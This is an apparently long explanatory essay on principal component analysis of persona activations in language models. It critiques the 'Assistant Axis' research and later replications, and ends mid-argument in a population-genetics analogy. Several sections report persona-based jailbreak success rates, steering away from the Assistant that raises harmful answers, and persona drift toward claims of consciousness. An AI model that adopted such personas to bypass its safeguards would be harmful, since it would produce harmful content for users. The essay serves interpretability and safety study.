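# When the leading principal component of persona activations reflects a real character dimension

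## What a principal component of persona activations is, and what it can and cannot show

A chat model can play many characters. When a user tells it to answer as a pirate, a tax consultant or a ghost, it changes its vocabulary, its opinions and its description of itself. Without such an instruction, it answers as the default Assistant, the helpful character its developers trained it to play.

To study how characters differ inside a model, researchers often record the numbers the model computes while it plays each of many characters, then run principal component analysis (PCA) on the records. PCA finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by how much the data vary along each. The direction with the most variance is the first principal component, or PC1, and the next is PC2. In the best-known result of this kind, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found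 that PC1 in three models ran from fantastical characters at one end to characters resembling the default Assistant at the other.

We need to know what PCA computes to judge whether such a direction can be read as a dimension of character, like extraversion in psychology. The computation is simple enough to do by hand.

### From responses to role vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Most persona studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a standard layer adds to the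 stream twice. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each token separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's initial representation plus everything the layers so far have added. In the Qwen3 model that *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines, the stream holds 4,096 numbers after each of 94 layers.

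A single activation mixes grammar, topic and the likely next word with whatever concerns the character, so researchers average over many. They write prompts that tell the model to play a character, put a fixed set of questions to it, and collect the responses, which they call rollouts. Lu and colleagues also had a second language model judge whether each response was in character, and dropped those that were not. The average over the remaining responses is the role vector. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) gives the recipe as a formula:

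$$v_p = \frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{q \in Q_p} \mathrm{pool}\big(h(p, q, y_{p,q})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the character, $Q_p$ is its set of rollouts, and $h$ is the activations at one chosen layer while the model writes response $y_{p,q}$. The pooling step averages over the tokens of the response. If every character answers the same questions, the role vectors should share much of what is due to the topic. They differ in everything that goes with the character, including sentence length and word choice as well as anything one would call personality.

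Studies compute persona vectors in different ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* takes its vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Such a vector reflects the instruction to play a character, while an average over responses reflects how the model plays it. Principal components computed from the two may differ, even though both are labeled "persona".

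### PCA on four role vectors

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) summarizes the method in three steps: arranging the data as a table, subtracting the mean of each measurement, and finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates, formality and caution, and four characters have the role vectors (7,6), (3,4), (6,7) and (4,3).

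The mean of the four is (5,5). Subtracting it, which statisticians call centring, leaves (2,1), (−2,−1), (1,2) and (−1,−2).

The covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how the two vary together. The variance of formality is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and caution has the same. Their covariance is the average of the products, (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. So the matrix is

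$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show why the principal components are eigenvectors of $C$. The variance of the data along a direction $a$ of length 1 is $a^{\top}Ca$, and maximising it gives $Ca = \lambda a$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along $a$. In the example, multiplying $C$ by (1,1) gives (4.5, 4.5) and by (1,−1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. Scaled to length 1, PC1 is (1,1)/√2 and PC2 is (1,−1)/√2.

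| Role vector | After centring | Position on PC1 | Position on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,6) | (2,1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (3,4) | (−2,−1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| (6,7) | (1,2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| (4,3) | (−1,−2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |

PC1 accounts for 4.5 of the total variance of 5, so it explains 90% of the variance. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of items, which changes the eigenvalues to 6 and 0.67 but leaves the 90% unchanged.) *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses a related summary, the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio estimates how many directions effectively carry the variation. Here it is 25/20.5, or about 1.2, compared with 2 for two equally important directions.

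PC1 in this example weights formality and caution equally, so a character's position on it is, up to a constant factor, the average of the two. PCA returns that average whether or not anything in the model computes it. Similarly, in a real dataset of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, Jolliffe and Cadima find that PC1 explains 78.8% of the variance. All nine weights have the same sign, so they interpret PC1 as a weighted average and call it overall size.

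"Loading" has different meanings in statistics and persona research. Statisticians usually use it for a component's weight on a measured variable, here 0.71 for each coordinate, and call an item's position on the component its "score". In persona research, a role's loading is the cosine similarity between its vector and the component, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. By that measure, the centred vector (2,1) has a loading of 0.95 on PC1 and 0.32 on PC2.

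The sign of a component is arbitrary. If (1,1)/√2 is an eigenvector, then so is (−1,−1)/√2, with the same eigenvalue, and different software may return either. When consultants are at the positive end of a component and ghosts are at the negative end, this means only that they are at opposite ends. Anyone comparing components from two models has to align the signs first.

Three things besides character can determine the direction of PC1. Including many examples of one contrast in the list of characters increases the variance along that contrast. The vector the researcher subtracts sets the point from which PCA measures spread. The geometry of the data can also produce a dominant component by itself, for instance when one coordinate has far larger values than the rest.

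### Four claims about one direction

A statement such as "the main axis of persona space is likeness to the Assistant" can contain four claims: that the role vectors vary most along this direction, that the direction would reappear with other characters, that the model uses it in its computations, and that it is a single character trait. Authors easily conflate such claims. For example, *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on persona vectors, describes the Assistant Axis as the first principal component (PC1). Lu and colleagues instead define it as a separate contrast vector that resembles PC1, and they caution that the resemblance may not hold in other models.

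#### The role vectors vary most along it

The eigenvalues show that PC1 is the direction of largest variance, but this is a weak claim, because every data set with any spread has such a direction. Shlens lists the belief that large variance marks important structure among the assumptions behind PCA, and notes that it is sometimes false. To show that PC1 reflects more than this, a researcher needs a null model, which describes what the analysis would return if the claimed structure were absent, and a share of variance clearly above what that model predicts. The gap between PC1 and PC2 matters too. In a circular cloud of points all directions have the same variance, and when the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, small accidents in the data determine the direction of PC1.

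A percentage of variance explained is also only meaningful if we know which variance it is a share of. Normally it is the variance among role vectors, after averaging has removed most of the variation between tokens. In ordinary chat responses, Lu and colleagues found that all the components of their persona space together accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations. They suggest that the content and syntax of the responses account for much of the rest.

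#### It would reappear with other characters

Adding two characters to the worked example changes which direction is PC1. One is very formal and reckless, at (9,1), and the other is casual and very careful, at (1,9). The mean stays at (5,5), but the largest eigenvalue is now 11, and its eigenvector, (1,−1)/√2, accounts for 79% of the variance. This direction was previously PC2, and it is now PC1 even though the model and the four original role vectors have not changed.

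Jolliffe and Cadima therefore call PCA mainly a descriptive tool, whose components depend on the data set. They also warn that when items are far fewer than variables, a sample's components can bear little resemblance to the population's, at least in models with a few structured directions and very many noisy ones. This warning is relevant to persona research, where a few hundred role vectors sit in a space of thousands of dimensions.

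Supporting this claim requires a high cosine similarity between the PC1s from two lists of characters, the second preferably drawn up by somebody else using another method. Repeating the analysis on random halves of one list is a useful minimum, but both halves inherit any slant in the list. Agreement between models doesn't test whether PC1 depends on the list. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the role loadings on PC1 correlate above 0.92 for every pair of models, but all three models played characters from the same list, which the researchers call likely incomplete. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It reports that persona components in two smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, are stable across layers and across different personas, with average rank correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.85.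 This gives some support to the idea of a shared structure, but stability across one study's personas is weaker evidence than recovering the same component from an independently chosen set.

#### The model computes with it

A direction can clearly separate characters in recorded activations without affecting how the model predicts its next word. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature of a concept only if its activation predicts the concept and the structure is causally relevant to the concept's expression. PCA can find a direction that may meet the first condition, but testing the second requires an experiment.

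In steering, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs and see how its behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with activations from another and measure how much the output changes. For a persona component, the informative tests would be deleting only the part of the activation along PC1, to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and transplanting only that part from one character's run into another's, to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Either result means little without a comparison, since a large enough change along many directions will disturb a model's output. The obvious controls are changes of the same size along random directions and along PC2.

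Even when steering along a direction works, the model may also represent the same concept in other ways. In their survey, Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers found a single direction that makes a model more or less willing to decline requests. That direction may not be the only one involved, or capture everything about how the model represents refusal. Barez and colleagues also have reservations about using PCA to find candidate directions. In one recent benchmark, PCA did worse than most alternatives at both steering and detecting concepts. They suggest that the method may not suit the data, because PCA's directions must be perpendicular while the features in a network may correlate or overlap.

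#### It is one character trait

Psychologists who explain behaviour by a trait usually mean a latent trait, an unobserved property that is supposed to cause many observed behaviours to vary together. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* writes this as $y = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon$. In this model, a change in the trait $\eta$ changes the observed behaviours $y$. The matrix $\Lambda$ gives the strength of each behaviour's response to the trait, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever else affects each behaviour.

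The researcher computes a persona's position on PC1 from its coordinates, as a teacher adds up marks on separate questions, so the position does not cause the coordinates any more than the total causes the marks. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares thermometers with economic indices. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, so a factor that summarises the readings represents a real cause, whereas an economic index summarises an economic situation without causing any of it. PC1 can be dominant whether or not it represents a real cause of the coordinates.

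PCA can do little to choose between two explanations of the four role vectors. In the first, a single trait raises formality and caution together, with some noise. In the second, one cause moves characters along (2,1) and produces the first pair of vectors, while a separate cause moves them along (1,2) and produces the second pair. The second explanation fits the four points exactly, but PCA could never return both of its directions, because they are about 37 degrees apart and principal components must be perpendicular. PC1 runs midway between them. Shlens gives data on non-perpendicular axes as a standard case in which PCA fails.

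A trait claim makes predictions that can fail. If one trait is the common cause, the behaviours should no longer be correlated among characters with the same amount of it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calls this condition local independence. Testing it takes many behaviours, because with only two coordinates, removing PC1 leaves every point on a single line, so a perfect correlation remains whether or not one trait is the common cause. An intervention would provide stronger evidence. Raising the supposed trait should shift the behaviours together in the proportions given by $\Lambda$, including behaviours that were not used to find the direction.

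Even a trait that passed would describe differences between characters. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that using a latent variable model commits researchers to the trait's real existence, and that a model of differences between people does not by itself describe a causal process inside any one of them. Likewise, a component computed across hundreds of a language model's characters describes how those characters differ from one another. Researchers have to take measurements within conversations to learn whether a single character moves along the same line during a conversation.

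## The Assistant Axis: 275 characters in three language models

Lu and colleagues wanted to map the characters a chat model can play and find where the default Assistant sits among them. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, covers three models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. None was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering.

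People use the name "Assistant Axis" both for PC1 and for the separate contrast vector, which the researchers defined after seeing PC1. A result about one is only partial evidence about the other.

### Building the role vectors

The researchers developed a list of 275 roles in repeated exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. The roles are human and non-human, and include a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, Claude also wrote five system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), such as an order to act as a programmer. A set of 240 questions was meant to draw different answers from different characters, for instance by asking how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under all five prompts for each role, giving 1,200 rollouts per role and 330,000 per model.

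The judging model, gpt-4.1-mini, labelled a response "fully role-playing" if the responding model took on the character and never mentioned being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if it still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded the rest. They averaged the two groups separately, and a role needed at least ten responses in one of them to be kept. The robot role, for example, could yield both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector.

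This left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Since there are 275 roles, at least 173, 188 and 102 of them must appear twice. The "somewhat" vectors come from responses in which the model still calls itself an AI, so including them probably adds variance along the contrast the researchers later found. The vectors also differ in reliability, because an average over ten responses is much noisier than one over 1,200.

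Each vector is the average of the residual stream at the model's middle layer over all response tokens. The researchers subtracted the mean of the vectors and ran PCA. They also put the same questions to each model without a character, using either one of four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", or no system prompt. The average over these responses is the default Assistant's vector. The PCA did not include this vector, so its position on the components was not fixed in advance.

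### What PC1 separates

It takes four components to explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Since PC1 is the largest component, its share must be at least 17.5% in Gemma, about 9% in Qwen and just under 4% in Llama. These are only lower limits, but they show that PC1 may be more dominant in some of the models than in others. Lu and colleagues take the small number of dimensions as a sign that they have captured important parts of persona space. That is hard to judge without a null model, since averages over hundreds of answers to the same questions might fall into a few dimensions whatever characters the model was playing.

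To interpret a component, the researchers looked at the roles with the strongest loadings. In Qwen, evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst and consultant are at one end of PC1, and bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile and actor are at the other. The other models have similar lists, with engineer and forecaster at one end and bard and prophet at the other in Gemma.

The activations of two models have different coordinates, so one cannot take the cosine between their PC1s. The researchers instead correlated the role loadings, which measures whether the same characters score high and low in both models. The correlations are above 0.92 for PC1 and lower for the later components. Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89 on PC2, which runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but Gemma's PC2 runs from informal to systematic roles and correlates below 0.61 with the others.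 On PC3, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's PC3 is nearly unrelated to either.

This drop suggests that the shared characters and questions alone don't guarantee agreement, because PC2 and PC3 should then agree as well as PC1 does. However, we would also expect the strongest contrast in a shared list to reappear most reliably.

The default Assistant's position is better evidence for the interpretation. The researchers measured where its vector falls between the lowest and highest role on each of the top ten components. It is near an extreme only on PC1, where it is 0.03 of the range from one end. On the other nine, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 of the range from the nearer end.

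The researchers also repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles. For each trait, such as "dramatic" or "acerbic", they instructed the model to show it and then to avoid it, and subtracted the second average activation from the first. In PCA on these trait vectors, only the first four components are needed to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and the first seven in Llama. PC1 runs from traits like calm, methodical and conscientious to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter, with correlations above 0.81 between models. In Gemma and Qwen it looks like composure versus volatility, while in Llama it looks more like agreeableness versus antagonism. The researchers read this as further evidence that likeness to the Assistant is a salient property of a persona. The similar result from a different kind of vector is useful, but the traits came from the same source as the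 roles, and the resemblance depends on which traits one would expect an assistant to have.

These results would also fit a PC1 that separates plain from theatrical writing. Evaluators, analysts and engineers explain things in plain, orderly prose, as does the default Assistant, while bards, prophets and ghosts speak theatrically. A component based on style would therefore have nearly the same roles at its ends, put the Assistant in the same place, and probably reappear in any model given the same list of characters. To tell a difference in style from a difference in character, we would need roles that combine them in unusual ways, such as a blackmailer who writes like an accountant or a devoted helper who speaks in verse. The distinction may matter, because the angel and the demon are at a similar distance from the Assistant, although an angel should be much closer to it in helpfulness and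 harmlessness.

### The contrast vector and its angle to PC1

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used the difference between two averages:

$$c = \bar{d} - \bar{r}_{\text{full}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the default Assistant's average activation and $\bar{r}_{\text{full}}$ is the mean of the fully role-playing vectors.

The contrast vector separates the Assistant from the average character by construction. Subtracting the average character from the pirate would likewise give an axis with the pirate at one end. We therefore can't learn anything about how a model organises its characters from the vector's existence alone. Its agreement with PC1, however, was not guaranteed by construction.

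The cosine similarity between the contrast vector and PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. The square of the cosine is the share of the contrast vector's squared length that lies along PC1, so that share is at least about 50% at the middle layers and at least 36% elsewhere.

Comparing the cosine of 0.71 with that of random directions makes it look more impressive than it should, because the comparison assumes that the contrast vector could have pointed anywhere. The vector is a difference between averages of one model's answers to one set of questions, and such differences are concentrated in a few directions, since four components hold 70% of the variance. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 5,000 dimensions, a realistic size for a residual stream, that is 0.014,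 so 0.71 would be 50 times the typical value.

A fairer comparison is with the characters themselves. The average squared cosine between PC1 and the centred role vectors, weighted by each vector's squared length, equals PC1's share of the variance. In Gemma, that share is at least 17.5%, so a typical character has a cosine with PC1 of 0.42 or more, positive or negative. If the share were 40%, the typical value would be 0.63. The Assistant's 0.71 is modestly higher. One could test this directly by putting each of the 275 characters in the Assistant's place, computing its contrast vector, and counting how many match PC1 as closely.

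To place the default Assistant on PC1, one subtracts the mean of the role vectors from its vector and projects the difference onto PC1. The contrast vector is almost the same difference, except that its mean leaves out the "somewhat" vectors. The Assistant's position at the end of PC1 and the contrast vector's cosine with PC1 therefore measure nearly the same thing, and should not count as two pieces of evidence.

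### Steering, drift and capping

Lu and colleagues next tested whether the contrast vector affects behaviour. They added multiples of it to the middle layer at every token and ran two evaluations.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models often took on the role but still called themselves AIs. When steered away from the Assistant, all three took on new identities more often. Asked where it came from, Qwen, playing an economist, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma took on non-human identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began to write mystical, poetic prose.

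The second evaluation used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona likely to give them. Without steering, these succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly because the models redirected the question to something harmless. Steering away from the Assistant slightly increased harmful answers.

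The researchers repeated both evaluations with PC1 and found broadly similar effects. They report no control runs with random directions of the same length. A general disturbance is still an unlikely explanation, because pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects on harmful answers, and the responses remained coherent at moderate strengths. The experiments support the claim that the model's behaviour depends on something along this direction, but they don't establish what it is. A push from theatrical towards plain expository writing might also make a model stop speaking as a villain and give less of the villain's advice.

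Another experiment measured positions without changing them. The researchers opened conversations with each of the 275 roles and ten harmless questions, recorded the position of each of the 2,750 replies on the contrast vector, and then followed each reply with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more harmful answers followed. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the Assistant end, while their rate after distant replies depended on the character, with the demon giving more of them than the angel.

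Positions also shift during ordinary conversation, which the researchers call persona drift. They had other language models play users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic. The tested models mostly stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply moved from the previous one. So position depends largely on what the user has just asked for. This could happen because the model is moving out of its Assistant character, but we would see the same result if the direction mainly reflected the kind of text the model was producing.

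To counter the drift, the researchers developed activation capping. With $v$ as the contrast vector scaled to length 1, they changed each activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The product $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis and $\tau$ is a floor. If the floor is 5, the rule adds $2v$ to an activation at position 3, raising it to 5, and leaves an activation at position 7 unchanged. The rule worked best when applied at eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked these settings from a sweep that used the same kinds of tests, so the figure is likely to be somewhat optimistic. Anthropic, which employs three of the five authors,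 reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary.

The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions in their collected rollouts, and they note that the default Assistant's average lies at about the same point. That is surprisingly low for the character that is supposed to mark the top of the scale. One possible reason is that this pool differs from the one used in the PCA. It has 912,000 rollouts, and more than half apparently come from the trait experiment, in which the model may often have gone on speaking as an assistant. Whatever the reason, a character at the extreme among averaged characters is not necessarily at the extreme among individual responses.

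In both Qwen and Llama, capping along PC1 reduced harmful answers by less than capping along the contrast vector did. (The researchers used different software for these runs, which lowered scores on the evaluations by 2 to 3%, so the losses in capability are harder to compare.) In the main text, they describe the contrast vector as "equally as effective" as PC1, but their appendix shows that it works better for capping. This is consistent with the angle between the two. If half of the contrast vector is perpendicular to PC1, some of what makes capping work may be in that half, in which case the success of capping is weaker evidence about the main component of persona space than it first appears.

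### Where PC1 and the Assistant come apart

The clearest counter-example, in the same appendix, is Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release in the same family as Llama 3.3. Lu and colleagues used it, along with Gemma 2 27B, for experiments that needed both an instruct model and its base model, which has been trained on general text but not yet as an assistant. In Llama 3.1, PC1 did not clearly separate characters similar to the Assistant from the others, and the default Assistant's vector did not fall at one end. Steering the base model along PC1 gave ambiguous results, while steering it along the contrast vector gave clearer ones.

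PC1 matched the Assistant direction in three of the four instruct models, and the exception, Llama 3.1, has the same size and family as one of those three. If PC1 reflected a basic feature of how chat models represent character, we would expect the match to hold from one release to the next. Perhaps Llama 3.1 still has the Assistant direction, but it explains slightly less variance than another contrast and so comes second or third. That would only slightly weaken the idea that models represent likeness to the Assistant, but it would be a serious problem for the practice of identifying that property with the largest component.

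The researchers fed responses written by the instruct version of Gemma through the base version, then computed role vectors and components from the base model's activations. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. From this, the researchers suggest that the dimensions of persona space probably exist before a model learns to be an assistant.

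The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models processed the same text, and activations depend on the text as well as on a model's weights. The ghost's responses already differed from the consultant's in vocabulary, tone and subject before the base model processed them, and those differences were the same in both analyses. The instruct model was also trained from the base model and probably still processes English in mostly the same way. We should therefore expect similar components whether or not the base model has any organised set of characters. The result shows that the base model represents the differences between these texts much as the instruct model does. Testing whether it has a similar persona space of its own would require having it write the characters' responses itself, or at least using text written by people.

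The individual role vectors match even more closely, with cosines above 0.99, but the researchers compared the same role on the same text, so this result has the same weakness. A cosine of 0.93 also allows visible differences. Only the bohemian, the bard and the engineer appear on both models' lists of the ten roles at the ends of PC1.

Steering provides better evidence about base models. The researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. When they added the instruct model's contrast vector, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Here the base model wrote the text, so the direction must already have had some meaning in that model. But the direction came from the instruct model, and the experiment doesn't show that it is the base model's main dimension of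 character. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its summary, that the axis was also extracted from base models and the two versions were very similar. The study itself reports such an extraction only for Gemma, from the shared text.

Lu and colleagues have changed how they describe their main result since the preprint. In that abstract, they wrote that "the leading component of this persona space is an 'Assistant Axis'". In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they write that they find an Assistant Axis in the models' "activation space" and don't mention a leading component. They also dropped the sentences about pre-trained models and the mystical speaking style, but the statements about steering, drift and capping are unchanged. The later wording fits the contrast vector and, unlike the earlier wording, is consistent with the result for Llama 3.1.

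### Later tests of the axis

A different list of characters can give a different PC1. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) examines social roles at levels from small-scale to large-scale in two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model. The small-to-large direction has a cosine of only 0.23 with the Assistant direction in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama. After the Assistant direction is removed from it, it still has an alignment with PC1 of 0.94 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, whereas the Assistant direction has almost no alignment with PC1 once the small-to-large direction is removed.

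For these roles, the main component is about social scale, and likeness to the Assistant contributes little to it. The models are smaller than those of Lu and colleagues, so the list of characters may not fully explain the difference in results. The study also has no permutation test for the variance of its PC1, and it describes the two directions as overlapping, not independent. But we would expect a result like this if the choice of characters largely determines which contrast becomes the first component.

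The contrast vector has replicated better, at least in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed it for Qwen 3 32B using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and got a vector with a cosine of 0.964 to the published one. Two of their own English runs have a cosine of 0.969 with each other. An average stabilizes quickly as one adds roles, which helps anyone who wants to use the vector. The agreement is weaker evidence about PC1, because PC1 depends on how the roles vary around their average and because the 30 roles came from the original list.

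The result was different when they translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages. Cosines with the English vector ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. Noise explains little of the gap. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so if the English and Swahili vectors differed only by noise, we would expect their cosine to be about 0.93 (the square root of 0.969 × 0.886). Vectors from languages with more text on the web tended to be closer to the English vector (rank correlation 0.774). Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.62 despite being well represented on the web, which is surprising for a model from a Chinese company.

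Yoo and colleagues also found that the default Assistant lies above the English floor for activation capping in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping at that floor would alter the model's normal state in those 30. The vectors do share some meaning across languages. In 26 languages, "recommendations" or "policies" came at the top of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce. No human checked the translations, and poor role-playing in languages with little training data could account for part of the difference between languages. Even so, a single Assistant Axis seems too simple a description of this model.

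*Where is the Mind?* reports two small experiments with the axis in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model drifts into claiming to be conscious. In the first, the researchers capped activations only while the model was writing its replies. This kept the replies near the Assistant end of the axis, but positions during the user's messages hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user while it reads. If so, a position on the axis describes whoever is speaking, and it measures the model's own character only while the model is speaking.

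In the second experiment, they edited the information stored from the model's earlier replies, which later tokens draw on, shifting it along the axis by about 15%. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. This intervention is more precise than ordinary steering because it changed only the model's internal record of the conversation and left the text the same. The result supports a causal role for the direction, though in a single conversation.

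*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed look at what the axis might consist of. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper compares three situations in Gemma-3-4B: the default Assistant, four role-played characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories about characters.

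They identified 11 features that made the text more literary when amplified and more like the Assistant when suppressed. To measure this effect, they built their own contrast vector, from the Assistant to the four characters. Adding any vector that points partly along such an axis will move the activation along it, whatever the vector represents. They therefore also steered with 40 randomly chosen features, fitted a line predicting the shift from each feature's cosine with the axis, and counted only the movement beyond that prediction. The original steering experiments lack this sort of geometry-matched control.

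All 11 features moved the model in the expected direction at the layer where their effect was largest, by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random features' shifts. The stronger effects are convincing, but a value of 1.0 is not unusual for a random feature, especially after picking its best layer. The very small p-values mainly reflect how consistent the effect is across prompts. In a separate control, the researchers steered along 150 random directions. Of these, 86 changed the text in some consistent way, but none brought out the Assistant. This makes it less likely that any large enough disturbance produces Assistant-like behaviour.

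Danilov and colleagues also found that the model keeps much of the Assistant character when it role-plays. Features for the Assistant's typical behaviours, such as reassuring the user or offering help, were active in 82% of default responses on average and 57% of role-played ones, but in almost none of the stories. A second set of features is associated with immersion, where the model speaks as the character instead of commenting from outside. One of these was active in 4% of default responses, 45% of responses as the teacher, nearly all responses as the other characters, and all of the stories. The main findings recurred in Llama-3.1-8B with a separately trained autoencoder.

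If this is right, moving from the Assistant to a role-played character involves at least two changes, a partial loss of the Assistant's habits and the start of immersion. Their proportions can vary, since in stories the immersion is complete and the Assistant's habits are nearly absent. A contrast vector between the Assistant and a set of characters would combine both changes in one direction. The study used only four characters and emotionally charged prompts, and some of its labels depend on a language model's judgement. It also didn't use PCA, so it doesn't show whether PC1 in the larger models is a similar mixture.

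## Population genetics: how the choice of samples and smooth gradients shape components

Population geneticists have used PCA since the 1970s, on data that look much like role vectors. Each person or population is represented by a list of numbers, one for each genetic marker (a place in the genome where people differ), and there are usually far more markers than people. Unlike persona researchers, geneticists know where their samples came from and have independent evidence of the populations' history from archaeology and ancient DNA. This has let them find out when a component that looked meaningful was misleading.

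The best-known case is a set of maps that Paolo Menozzi, Alberto Piazza and Luca Cavalli-Sforza made in 1978. They ran PCA on the frequencies of gene variants in different parts of Europe, with one row for each place, and shaded each map by the places' positions on one component. On the map of PC1, the shading changed steadily from south-east to north-west. Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues interpreted this gradient as the result of farmers spreading out of the Near East in the Neolithic. They later made similar maps of Africa and Asia, and interpreted the peaks as the starting points of other migrations.

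### Gradients without migrations

Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* that maps like these can appear without any large migration. They can arise just because genetic similarity declines with distance, as it does wherever people mostly have children with others who live nearby.

For example, four villages stand in a row, and we record three markers, each with two variants written as 0 and 1. Only the first marker changes between villages 1 and 2, only the second between 2 and 3, and only the third between 3 and 4, so the two end villages differ at all three.

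| Village | Markers | Position on PC1 | Position on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0,0) | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | (1,0,0) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1,1,0) | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (1,1,1) | 0.85 | 0.35 |

PC1 explains 68% of the variance and puts the villages in order. PC2 explains 20% and separates the two end villages from the two in the middle. Each step along the row changes a different marker, and PC1 blends all three, with weights of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5. Someone who saw only PC1 might mistake this blend for a single underlying property that increases from village 1 to village 4. PC1 is the largest component because villages are more alike the closer they are.

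The general argument uses the covariances between places instead of those between markers. PCA can start from either, and the places end up in the same positions. Suppose that many populations lie at equal intervals around a ring, and that the covariance between two of them depends only on the number of steps $d$ between them. Call it $c(d)$. Now take a wave around the ring, with the value $\cos(\omega j)$ at population $j$. Multiplying the covariance matrix by this wave gives, at population $j$,

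$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\big(\omega(j+d)\big) = \Big(\sum_d c(d)\cos(\omega d)\Big)\cos(\omega j)$$

The sum runs over steps in both directions. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but they cancel because $c(d)$ is the same in either direction. This leaves the original wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue.

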